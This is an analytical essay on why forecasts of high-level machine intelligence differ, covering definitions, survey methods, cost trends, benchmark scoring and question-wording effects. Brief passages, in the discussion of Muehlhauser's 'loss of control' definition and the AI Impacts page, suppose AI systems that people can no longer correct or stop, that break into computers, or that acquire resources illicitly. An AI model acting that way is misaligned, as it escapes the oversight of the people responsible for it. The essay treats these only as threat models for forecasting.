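# Why forecasts of high-level machine intelligence stay ambiguous even when the term is defined precisely

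## What a forecast of high-level machine intelligence states

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines that can do most or all human tasks or jobs at least as well as people can. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more common and looser term for roughly the same thing. Researchers have predicted when HLMI would arrive since at least the early 1970s, when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled sixty-seven computer scientists. Predictions now range from the next few years to the next century, and some people say the machines already exist. Much of this spread comes from disagreement about how fast the technology will advance. But people also use the same name for different events, and some of that confusion remains even when the term is carefully defined.

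### Turing's two predictions

The problem predates the polls. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) asked whether machines can think and found the question hopeless as worded. Answering it from the common use of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he called absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before.

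Turing then made two predictions for about the year 2000. The first was that computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the correct identification after five minutes. The second was that the use of words and educated opinion would change so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". The first can be checked by running timed games with enough volunteers. The second is about people, and the obvious way to check it is a poll, a method Turing had just dismissed.

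Either prediction could come true without the other. A machine could win the game in a society that reserves the word "thinking" for living things. Or people could gradually start saying that their computers think, long before any computer could keep up a five-minute conversation.

The prediction about the game came true first, roughly 25 years late. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reviews the tests on large language models, the text-producing systems behind today's chatbots. In five-minute games run by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5, playing a persona, for the human 73% of the time. They were therefore right in 27% of games, far below the 70% ceiling. Whether the older GPT-4 succeeded depends on the standard used. With its best instructions, it passed for human in 49.7% of games, so judges were right about half the time, which satisfies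 the 70% prediction. But judges accepted real people as human in 66% of games, and GPT-4 fell short of that rate.

Even the result of the game is open to some dispute. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) removed the time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for a person. The model was GPT-4, so part of the difference may come from the model rather than the extra time. The result bears more on whether machines meet the original criterion, the comparison with the man and the woman, than on the prediction, which allowed the interrogator only five minutes. A stricter reader could also object that the successful models need far more storage than a billion binary digits, though hardly anyone without money on the outcome would press the point.

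The prediction about words has partly come true. When YouGov, a polling company, asked 1,110 American adults in July 2026 whether AI thinks better or worse than the average person, 33% answered better, 29% worse and 25% about the same. Most people accepted the comparison, though some who answered "worse" may have meant "not at all". Others still contradict the claim that machines think. In the AP Stylebook's *AI* guide, the Associated Press asks writers not to attribute human characteristics to AI systems, "since they do not have thoughts or feelings". In Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus grants that language models "pretty arguably" pass the Turing test, but he calls them deeply flawed imitators and doesn't accept that passing shows what many people thought it would. Someone who had forecast only that "machines will think by 2000" would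 have no way of telling whether the forecast had come true by now.

### An event and a distribution

A modern forecast of HLMI consists of an event and a probability distribution over the date of that event. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the event happens by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2070. If T is the arrival date and F(t) is the probability that T falls no later than year t, these are three points on the curve F(t): F(2030) = 0.1, F(2040) = 0.5 and F(2070) = 0.9.

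The year 2040 is the median, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to come by then as to come later or never. The three points also imply a 40% chance that it comes in the ten years to 2040, a 40% chance that it comes in the thirty years after that, and a 10% chance that it comes after 2070 or never. On average, a year in the 2030s is therefore three times as likely as a year in the following three decades. Quoting only "2040" leaves out these differences, as well as the 10% chance that the event comes by 2030.

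*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports 170 responses from four groups of experts who were asked a question of this form in 2012 and 2013. The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Here "median" means the middle answer among respondents, whereas earlier it meant the halfway point of one person's distribution. The mean of the 50% answers was later, at 2081, because respondents could choose a year as late as 5000 but no earlier than the year of the survey. For the 90% date, 28 people ticked "never", and those answers are excluded from both the median and the mean.

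*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, combines answers differently. It fits a smooth curve to each person's three points, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average crosses 50%. That year can differ from the median of the individual 50% dates. If three people give 60%, 50% and 5% for arrival by 2040, the median 50% date is 2040, but the averaged curve is only at about 38% that year and reaches 50% later. The curves come from the gamma family and approach 100% over time, so this method leaves no probability for "never" either.

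In both surveys, respondents also had to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. A researcher who expects a major war in the 2030s could therefore, without contradiction, answer "2040" and not expect HLMI in 2040.

### Which event

Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Grace and colleagues used the same term for a much higher bar, reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked separately about the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, whether or not anyone uses them for it. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform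 humans at most economically valuable work".

Other definitions are based on AI's effects on society. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that forecasters often make this definition checkable by requiring a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. They also point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

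It is easy to match a forecast date with the wrong definition. In a passage on how much survey wording matters, Sarma and colleagues attach the "most human professions" definition to the results that Grace and colleagues obtained with "every task". A machine that did 60% of professions as well as an ordinary practitioner, at twice the cost, would meet the first definition but fall far short of the second.

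All these definitions concern results. None of them requires the machine to reason as people do, contain a neural network, or be conscious. One reason is that nobody could be confident how the machine would be built. Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI and let respondents choose several. The most popular was cognitive science, chosen by 47.9%, while 39.6% chose artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's language models. A definition that required the most popular approach might well have excluded the systems that have since come closest to HLMI.

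The people who build a machine may not know how it works. Turing wanted to admit machines whose makers had built them largely by experiment and could not satisfactorily describe their operation. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave much the same reason in 2023 for defining AGI by capabilities rather than processes, but left open the possibility that a better understanding of how models work might later change the definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that this choice drops consciousness and sentience from the concept. In a footnote, however, they offer a decent argument for it, which is that whether human-like results require human-like processes is an empirical question that a definition should not settle in advance. That seems right for forecasting, because someone who wants to know when machines could do a translator's job can leave open whether those machines are conscious.

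The newer definitions differ from Turing's game in one respect, because the game rewards a machine for resembling a person. In a sample exchange in the 1950 paper, the witness takes about thirty seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets the sum wrong. Such an answer would help a machine pass as a person but would be useless in accounting. A machine that did these sums instantly and correctly would be closer to HLMI but would risk giving itself away in the game.

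### Four ways to be unsure

Even when the event is defined in writing, readers can be unsure about the forecast for quite different reasons. The survey by Müller and Bostrom contains an example of each.

The phrase "most human professions" is ambiguous. It can mean more than half of the professions on some list, or the professions in which most people work. If 100 of the 1,000 professions on a list employ 70% of all workers, a machine that masters only those 100 satisfies the second reading but not the first. The reverse is true of a machine that masters only the other 900. Müller and Bostrom noticed this afterwards and wrote that it might have been better to specify which they meant, which would have removed the ambiguity.

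"Typical human" is vague because it has borderline cases, even if it has only one meaning. One expert replied that they could not tell what a typical human is, though they eventually answered. A bookkeeper of average skill is typical and the best bookkeeper in the country is not, but even someone who knew everything about the work of those in between could not say whether some of them are typical. A survey designer can set the cutoff somewhere, such as at the median practitioner, but that is a decision about how to use the word, and no fact about bookkeepers requires it.

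A forecast also involves ordinary uncertainty about the date. Someone could settle every word of the definition and still not know when a machine will meet it, and the distribution is meant to represent this uncertainty. The fifty-three years between the median 10% date and the median 90% date roughly indicate how large it was in 2013, although some of that gap may come from respondents hedging over what the question meant. Evidence narrows this kind of uncertainty, and it ends if the event happens.

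The last kind is unawareness, which means not having thought of a possibility at all, as opposed to having thought of it and found it unlikely. When the questionnaire asked which research approaches would contribute, 32.5% of respondents ticked a box for methods "currently completely unknown". A forecaster can put a probability on that box as a whole, but cannot list the methods it covers. Unawareness plainly affects the date. It may also affect the definition, because a machine of an unforeseen kind could neither meet the wording nor miss it, even if the wording has no borderline cases today. Philosophers call this open texture.

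Suppose the 2013 definition is revised so that professions are weighted by the number of people who work in them, "most" means more than half, and the standard is the median practitioner. This fixes the two faults that careful wording can fix. A forecast that uses the revised definition can still be ambiguous, because the machine that is supposed to meet it does not exist yet, and neither do the professions and practitioners of the year in which the comparison will be made.

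## What a precise definition has to specify

The revised 2013 definition still doesn't specify what the machine may cost, how long it may take to learn a job, or whether anyone must have built it. A precise definition of HLMI has to specify which tasks or jobs count, what share of them the machine must do, and which human is the standard. It also has to specify how much training the machine gets, what it may cost, how fast it must work, and whether it must exist, be on sale or only be feasible. Changing any of these changes the event being forecast.

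### Three definitions from one author

Luke Muehlhauser made most of these choices explicitly in a report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, last updated in 2016. He started from Müller and Bostrom's phrase "most human professions" and added numbers to it. He then described two variants, one for people interested in the job market and one for people worried about losing control of AI.

| Setting | General HLMI | Job market | Loss of control |
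|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 95% of those on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics list | 70% | A chosen few, such as AI research, computer security, negotiation and intelligence analysis |
| Human standard | Median-skilled worker | Median-skilled worker | 90th-percentile worker |
| Training | At most 6 months | 12 months | 1 month |
| Cost | At most 10,000 times the worker's | The worker's | Any |

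An employer gains nothing by replacing a bookkeeper with a machine that costs as much as 10,000 bookkeepers, so a forecast about jobs needs a definition that limits the machine's cost to roughly that of a human worker. Cost matters much less if the worry is that people will no longer be able to correct or stop an AI system. A machine that is better than 90% of security professionals at breaking into computers could be dangerous even if only a rich government could afford to run it and it couldn't do physical jobs such as cutting hair.

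None of these definitions is harder to meet than another in every respect. The job-market version covers a smaller share of occupations than the general one and allows more training, but its cost limit is far lower, so a machine could meet either one first. The order follows logically only when one definition is at least as strict as another on every setting. Any machine that meets the strict definition then also meets the loose one, so a consistent forecaster must have F_strict(t) ≤ F_loose(t) for every year t. Muehlhauser complained that published forecasts rarely gave this much detail, which made it unclear how to combine them.

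Even with the numbers filled in, "six months of training" has at least two readings: six months of calendar time and six months of experience. For a person, these are about the same. A machine can run as thousands of copies that practice in parallel and pool what they learn, so it could collect centuries of experience in six months. A calendar limit would hardly restrict a developer with enough computers, while a limit on experience could exclude machines that learn the way today's language models do, from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

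### The cheap but slightly worse haircut

Muehlhauser's settings also assume we can tell whether a machine does a job as well as a person. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014), a page by a research group that studies AI forecasts, shows why this can be hard. Suppose AI replaces every hairdresser, and its haircuts are slightly worse in some respects but very cheap. If these haircuts don't count as matching human work, machines could replace everyone in this way before "human-level" AI arrives. If they do count, someone has to decide how much worse a haircut can be.

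AI Impacts rejects counting a machine as human-level when buyers prefer its product to a person's, because many machines already meet that standard. Most people buy factory-made suits even though a tailor's fit better, but people don't consider a clothing factory an HLMI.

The definitions already mentioned treat the haircut differently. Grace and colleagues required machines to do every task "better and more cheaply", so a worse haircut fails at any price. Under Muehlhauser's general definition, a machine's haircut passes if it is at least as good as the median hairdresser's. If it isn't, hairdressing can be among the 5% of occupations the machine may miss. That allowance is useful because one occupation that is hard to automate could otherwise delay the milestone for decades.

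AI Impacts makes a similar point about waiters. If a few customers insist on human waiters, machines can't fully compete for the job, but this would make little difference. Requiring AI to replace people in all economically useful skills is therefore too demanding for most purposes. The 2016 and 2022 expert surveys told respondents to ignore aspects of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being acceptable as a juror. This works well for jurors but less clearly for waiters, because their advantage depends on some customers' tastes.

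The same page distinguishes AI that can reproduce a human at any cost from AI that can do so at human cost. The first matters for how people will react to such a machine, or whether it might acquire resources illicitly, while the second matters for employment and economic growth. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, observed that people often imagine the two arriving together, apparently because they haven't distinguished them, although the first could come years earlier.

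### How many years the cost limit is worth

A rough calculation gives the number of years between the first machine that can do a job and one that does it for the same cost as a human worker. Suppose the first machine costs k times as much as the worker, and the price of that level of performance falls by a factor of r each year. After t years the machine costs k/rᵗ times as much as the worker, so the costs are equal when rᵗ = k, which gives t = ln k / ln r.

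In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, a machine that starts at Muehlhauser's limit of 10,000 times human cost would match human cost in about 3.6 years (ln 10,000 / ln 13). One that starts at 5 times human cost would take seven to eight months.

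The result depends on which price trend one uses. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimated price falls of 3.23-fold and 24.5-fold a year for two mathematics tests. Epoch AI had earlier found falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the performance level.

| Yearly fall in price | Years to parity from 10,000 times human cost | Years to parity from 5 times human cost |
|---|---|---|
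| 3.23-fold | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| 9-fold | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| 13-fold | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 24.5-fold | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| 900-fold | 1.4 | 0.2 |

All these figures rest on the big assumption that a trend in test scores holds for whole jobs. The 13-fold figure comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) also gives it as about 47% a quarter since 2023. Many jobs also need equipment. Suppose a robot roofer costs 10,000 times as much as a human one, with computing making up 9,990 of that and machinery the other 10. After 3.6 years, the computing costs about as much as one human roofer, but the whole robot still costs as much as eleven. The machinery would probably get cheaper much more slowly than the computing. For example, Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of AI has fallen 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

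A difference of 3.6 years is small compared with the 53 years between the median 10% and 90% dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey, but it matters a lot to someone who expects HLMI by 2030. Nobody will know the right value of k until HLMI exists.

The definition also needs a speed limit, since a cheap machine can still be slow. In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) point out that a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. Muehlhauser's definition has no speed limit, so both systems would meet it if they were cheap enough.

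### Levels of performance and generality

A definition can name several thresholds instead of one. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI", classifies systems by performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they do that well). An "Emerging" system equals an unskilled human or is somewhat better. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is Superhuman but narrow. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI, although they thought the leading language models were already Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays.

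People can use these labels to see where they mean different things by "AGI". Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best fits many existing definitions, but they match the definition in OpenAI's charter with Exceptional AGI, two levels higher. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets the bar for "full" AGI at or above the level of top human experts in essentially all cognitive tasks, and acknowledges that no human meets it.

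The percentiles mean little unless the definition specifies the comparison group. Morris and colleagues compare a machine only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its English writing against literate adults who are fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues, in a follow-up from the same company, propose comparing it with a demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Their list of abilities includes medical and legal knowledge, and a system could easily know more medicine than the median person in that sample but less than almost any doctor.

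Morris and colleagues define generality much less precisely. They include only non-physical tasks, so a Competent AGI could fail Muehlhauser's definition because it can't lay bricks. They don't list the tasks, and they leave open whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory and whether the people in the comparison may use tools.

"Levels of AGI" doesn't specify what share of tasks a system must pass. A Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult on "most cognitive tasks", but elsewhere the paper suggests the required share will be very high, though probably below 100%. Suppose a future benchmark has 200 tasks and a system reaches the median on 170 of them. It is a Competent AGI if "most" means a majority, but only an Emerging one if the threshold is 90%. A forecast of "Competent AGI by 2028" therefore specifies the percentile but leaves the rest, including the required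 share of tasks, to whoever builds the benchmark.

### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) specifies the tasks and their weights. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on test scores. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. They test ten broad domains, each worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% counts as AGI.

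| Domain (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

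One long-term memory storage task is to summarize the end of a draft novel that the user showed the system the day before. GPT-5 scored zero on this domain. Its full marks in mathematics don't help it remember the novel, but in the total score, points for mathematics can make up for points missing from memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90% in total while scoring zero on memory storage and having a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total.

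If the weakest domain counted instead of the average, GPT-5 would score 0%, and so would GPT-4. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a family of scores between these extremes, using the generalized mean of the domain scores s₁ to sₙ:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores lower the result more. The limit at p = 0 is the geometric mean, p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, and as p goes to minus infinity, only the weakest domain counts. Fourati considers that last rule impractical because the total rises only when the weakest domain improves. He instead averages the results for all p between −1 and 1. GPT-5 scores 58% with the ordinary average (a point above the total in the table), 16% with the geometric mean, 0% with the harmonic mean and 24% with Fourati's combined score.

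GPT-5's 16% also depends on the floor used in the calculation. The geometric mean of any set of numbers that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with a floor of one millionth, which he describes as a possible noise floor in the measurement. GPT-5 has one zero among ten domains, so a floor a hundred times higher would multiply its score by 100^(1/10), or about 1.6, and raise it to about 25%.

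Memory storage causes most of the disagreement between the rules. If GPT-5's score in that domain rose from 0% to 30% of the maximum and nothing else changed, the scores in the table would give an ordinary average of 60%, a geometric mean of 54%, a harmonic mean of 49% and a weakest-domain score of 30%.

The choice of rule makes no difference at a threshold of 100%, because no domain can score above its maximum, so any of these averages reaches 100% only when every domain does. The rule does matter for a forecaster who sets a lower threshold, such as 90%, or who extrapolates. A straight line through the total scores of GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025) reaches 100% around the start of 2029. The same method gives no date for the weakest-domain score, which is zero for both models.

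A definition also has to specify which domains to include. One standard version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half the weight to sensorimotor skill, so a system with perfect cognitive scores and no body would get 50%.

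The standard is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered all the tested abilities, rather than someone with a college degree. One of the hundred points is for keeping a musical beat, so a well-educated adult who can't do that would fall short of AGI.

### Which machine, and whether it has to exist

The scores for GPT-5 are now old, and there seem to be no published totals for 2026 models. Hendrycks and colleagues still list only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project's website, and in November 2026 *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the scores in the 2025 paper.

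AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) checks one such claim, about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, against many of the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. It finds good results on several and no direct evaluation on others. A definition also has to specify what counts as the machine, which is easy to overlook. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the organizers' standard harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. A definition with a 90% threshold on this test would have to specify the harness before anyone could say whether Astra had met it.

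Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including any built-in tools, and give the people in the comparison the same tools. They admit that the intelligence people attribute to a model then depends on its harness. That seems acceptable in a forecast about work, since employers will use the whole system.

A definition also has to state whether one machine must do everything. Muehlhauser wrote of "a machine", while Grace and colleagues wrote of "unaided machines", so a thousand specialized programs could meet their definition together. AGI Society gives a recent example. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The company said that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and that it then used Astra to formalize and verify it. The proof counts toward what OpenAI's machines can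 do together, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found it.

A definition also has to specify whether the machine must be on sale or only exist. If it only has to exist, a laboratory's internal model could meet the definition months before the public hears of it. Morris and colleagues want a demonstration of the capability to be enough, because requiring deployment would let legal and social obstacles delay the date. The 2016 and 2022 surveys included a similar instruction, "Think feasibility, not adoption". But "feasible" can be looser than "demonstrated". If an occupation has only two hundred practitioners, perhaps no company will ever build a machine for it, even if any competent team could. Automating that occupation would then be feasible but never demonstrated.

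### Choosing settings for a purpose

The main benefit of this detail is that people can find out whether they disagree. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of Astra, "I do think we're there". As AGI Society points out, neither gave a definition or a test. A critic who replies that Astra can't do some job may therefore not be contradicting either of them. If Huang had said that Astra scores 100% on the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, someone could have checked by running the tests.

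Research can't fully determine which settings are correct. It best supports the choice of the ten domains, most of which psychologists arrived at by analyzing test results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the definition some credit for this, since the definition's proponents can't revise the underlying theory to suit their verdict on a particular machine, but it treats the weights, the conditions for testing memory and the rule for combining scores as discretionary. The theory describes how abilities vary among people, and no fact about people determines that hearing should count for as much as reasoning in a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues call their equal weights one of many possible configurations.

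They chose those weights to reward breadth, and left out physical skill because they wanted to measure the mind. They have a separate term for the economic question, "Replacement AI", which performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people. A government planning for unemployment would learn more from forecasts of Replacement AI, or of Muehlhauser's job-market version, than from forecasts of when a machine will reach 100% on the ten domains. AI systems that break into computers could arrive before any of these milestones, so an agency worried about them may need a different forecast.

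## How far the wording of the question moves the forecast date

In 2023, two survey questions that seem to describe nearly the same event produced forecast dates 69 years apart. Changing a setting in a definition changes the event, so it should change the forecast too, but ideally a small change in wording would move the date only a little. The best test of this so far is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, where the two questions appeared. Grace and colleagues ran it in 2016, 2022 and 2023 among researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and gave different questions to randomly chosen parts of the same sample.

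### Every task and every occupation

One group of 1,714 forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, which requires machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group of 774 forecast full automation of labor (FAOL), which requires that, for any occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and ...". Both groups were told to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

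| Survey | HLMI, 10% date | HLMI, 50% date | FAOL, 10% date | FAOL, 50% date | Gap between 50% dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

This is odd because occupations consist of tasks. A surgeon examines patients, operates on them, writes notes and decides what to do next. If machines do each of these things better and more cheaply than a surgeon, nothing seems to remain of the job. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and could arrive earlier if some tasks belong to nobody's job. A consistent forecaster must have F_FAOL(t) ≥ F_HLMI(t) for every year t. In all three surveys, the respondents' combined answers put FAOL later than HLMI.

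The wording can also change the direction of the trend. Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for FAOL moved 26 years later. Some of this may be noise, since only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022. In 2023 both dates moved earlier, HLMI by 13 years and FAOL by 48.

Averaging partly explains why the 10% dates look much closer together. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the individual answers from 2023. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the event reached a given probability, and the other half gave its probability within a given number of years. The medians were as follows.

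| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The median respondent gave FAOL a 10% chance of arriving within 40 years, by 2063, yet the averaged curve reaches 10% in 2037. If one respondent in ten is certain that FAOL will arrive by 2037, the average for that year is 10% even if everyone else gives it no chance.

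### What could explain the gap

Random assignment rules out the possibility that different kinds of people answered the two questions. Selective skipping is also a poor explanation, because people answered on average 96% of the ordinary questions they saw, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Katja Grace published in October 2025 to answer criticisms of the method. The team also took care over the questions, testing them on people who said aloud what they thought each one meant as they took the survey.

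Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by wording alone. On this view, many researchers have no settled belief about when machines will outdo people and form one when asked. But respondents may have pictured two different events, in which case the gap comes from ambiguity in the questions. Clearer wording could fix that ambiguity, but it would do little to help if respondents have no settled belief.

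Another difference is that only the FAOL group first answered questions about particular occupations. They gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable and gave a date for that too. This could matter a great deal, because the date for "all occupations" is the date of the last one. Someone who has just thought about the job that seems hardest to automate will probably give a later date than someone who imagines a typical task. If this explains the gap, the FAOL answers may be better considered, and the HLMI group may have forgotten that "every" includes the hardest tasks.

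Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue undisturbed, and a researcher who expects a war could reasonably give a later date without that assumption. But a disruption would have to be very likely to explain the whole gap. According to Adamczewski, the averaged FAOL curve reaches 20% only in 2051, when the HLMI curve has already passed 50%. If both curves were one forecaster's predictions of the same event, the chance of that event by 2051 without the assumption would be at least (1 − q) × 0.5, where q is the chance of a major disruption by then. For this to be as low as 0.2, q must be at least 0.6. Nobody asked the respondents how likely they thought such a disruption was, but 60% seems far too high.

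Grace and colleagues suggested two further explanations in their January 2024 preprint, based partly on their experience testing the questions. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Or they may have taken FAOL to mean that employers had actually replaced the workers, contrary to the instruction. Grace and colleagues dropped both explanations from the October 2025 journal version and wrote only that participants may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected.

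Physical work can't fully explain the difference in dates. The 2023 respondents put the 50% date for automating AI researchers later than the date for HLMI, and AI research involves little manual work. When they named an occupation likely to be among the last automated, the largest group of answers, 91, fell under "Computer and Mathematical" jobs, followed by 77 for jobs in the life, physical and social sciences. No category of manual trades was among the five most common, although the third, healthcare, would include surgeons.

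The date for AI researchers also suggests that the questions about specific jobs don't fully explain the gap. Respondents gave that date before they were asked to think of the last job to go, and it was already later than the date for machines accomplishing every task. Confusion between what machines can do and when they are adopted fits this result better. "Automating AI researchers" easily suggests laboratories without people, while "accomplishing a task" suggests a demonstration. But this is a guess, because the survey had no question about what respondents had in mind.

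The design can therefore show that the FAOL questions as a whole produced later answers, but it can't show how much of the 69-year gap each cause explains. Everyone who forecast FAOL had first answered the questions about specific jobs, and everyone who forecast HLMI had received the instruction about science. A better experiment would vary the definition, the earlier questions and the instruction independently, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. The 2,488 people who answered in 2023 would have given each version about 311 respondents, more than the FAOL group of 2022. To test whether respondents confuse feasibility with adoption, the team could ask each of them for two dates, one for when machines could do a job and one for when they will have taken it over. Respondents who had been thinking of adoption would presumably move the first date earlier once they saw the second question.

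### The same definition, asked in two ways

The other framing effect in the survey is easier to interpret because the definition stays the same. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. In the fixed-years version, they gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each version yields three points on the same curve F(t), so a person with a definite curve in mind would give consistent answers to both.

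In 2023, the 875 people who answered the first version forecast a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, while the 837 who answered the second, fixed-years version forecast a 50% chance within 34 years. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between the resulting dates of 2040 and 2057. Grace and colleagues gave the two versions equal weight because they didn't know which was more accurate. The fixed-years version had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

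Adamczewski shows that the effect also appears in a question about one occupation, retail salespeople, rather than all human work. The median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, only about 15% of people put the 50% date in 2043 or later. The two groups disagreed even though the job is familiar and the question has fewer obscure parts than one about every task.

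The cause of this effect is unclear, but people without a ready-made forecast may start from whatever numbers the question contains. "Within 10 years" sounds soon, so they give a small probability, while "a 10% chance" sounds modest, so they give a nearby year. A better definition of HLMI would not remove the effect, whatever its cause. Because the event is the same in both versions of the question, the effect also gives a rough idea of how much the answers vary with wording alone. Asking for the probability by fixed years doubles the forecast waiting time for HLMI. Asking about occupations instead of tasks roughly quadruples it, from 24 years to 93. This larger effect makes it somewhat more likely that respondents thought tasks and occupations were different things, though two framing effects needn't be the same size.

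In a third approach, Grace and colleagues estimated the date indirectly. They asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time, then extended the trend in a straight line. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. Most respondents had seen progress speed up, so a straight line should, if anything, give too late a date. But matching people in one research area is much easier than outdoing them at everything, so it would be unwise to conclude from this that the HLMI date is right.

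### Which date gets reported

Grace and colleagues publish the HLMI and FAOL dates side by side, but publications that repeat a date from the survey usually give only the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at twenty publications that cite the 2023 results. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. A reader of this literature would mostly learn that AI researchers expect machines to outdo people around 2047, and seldom that the same survey produced a date of 2116 for FAOL.

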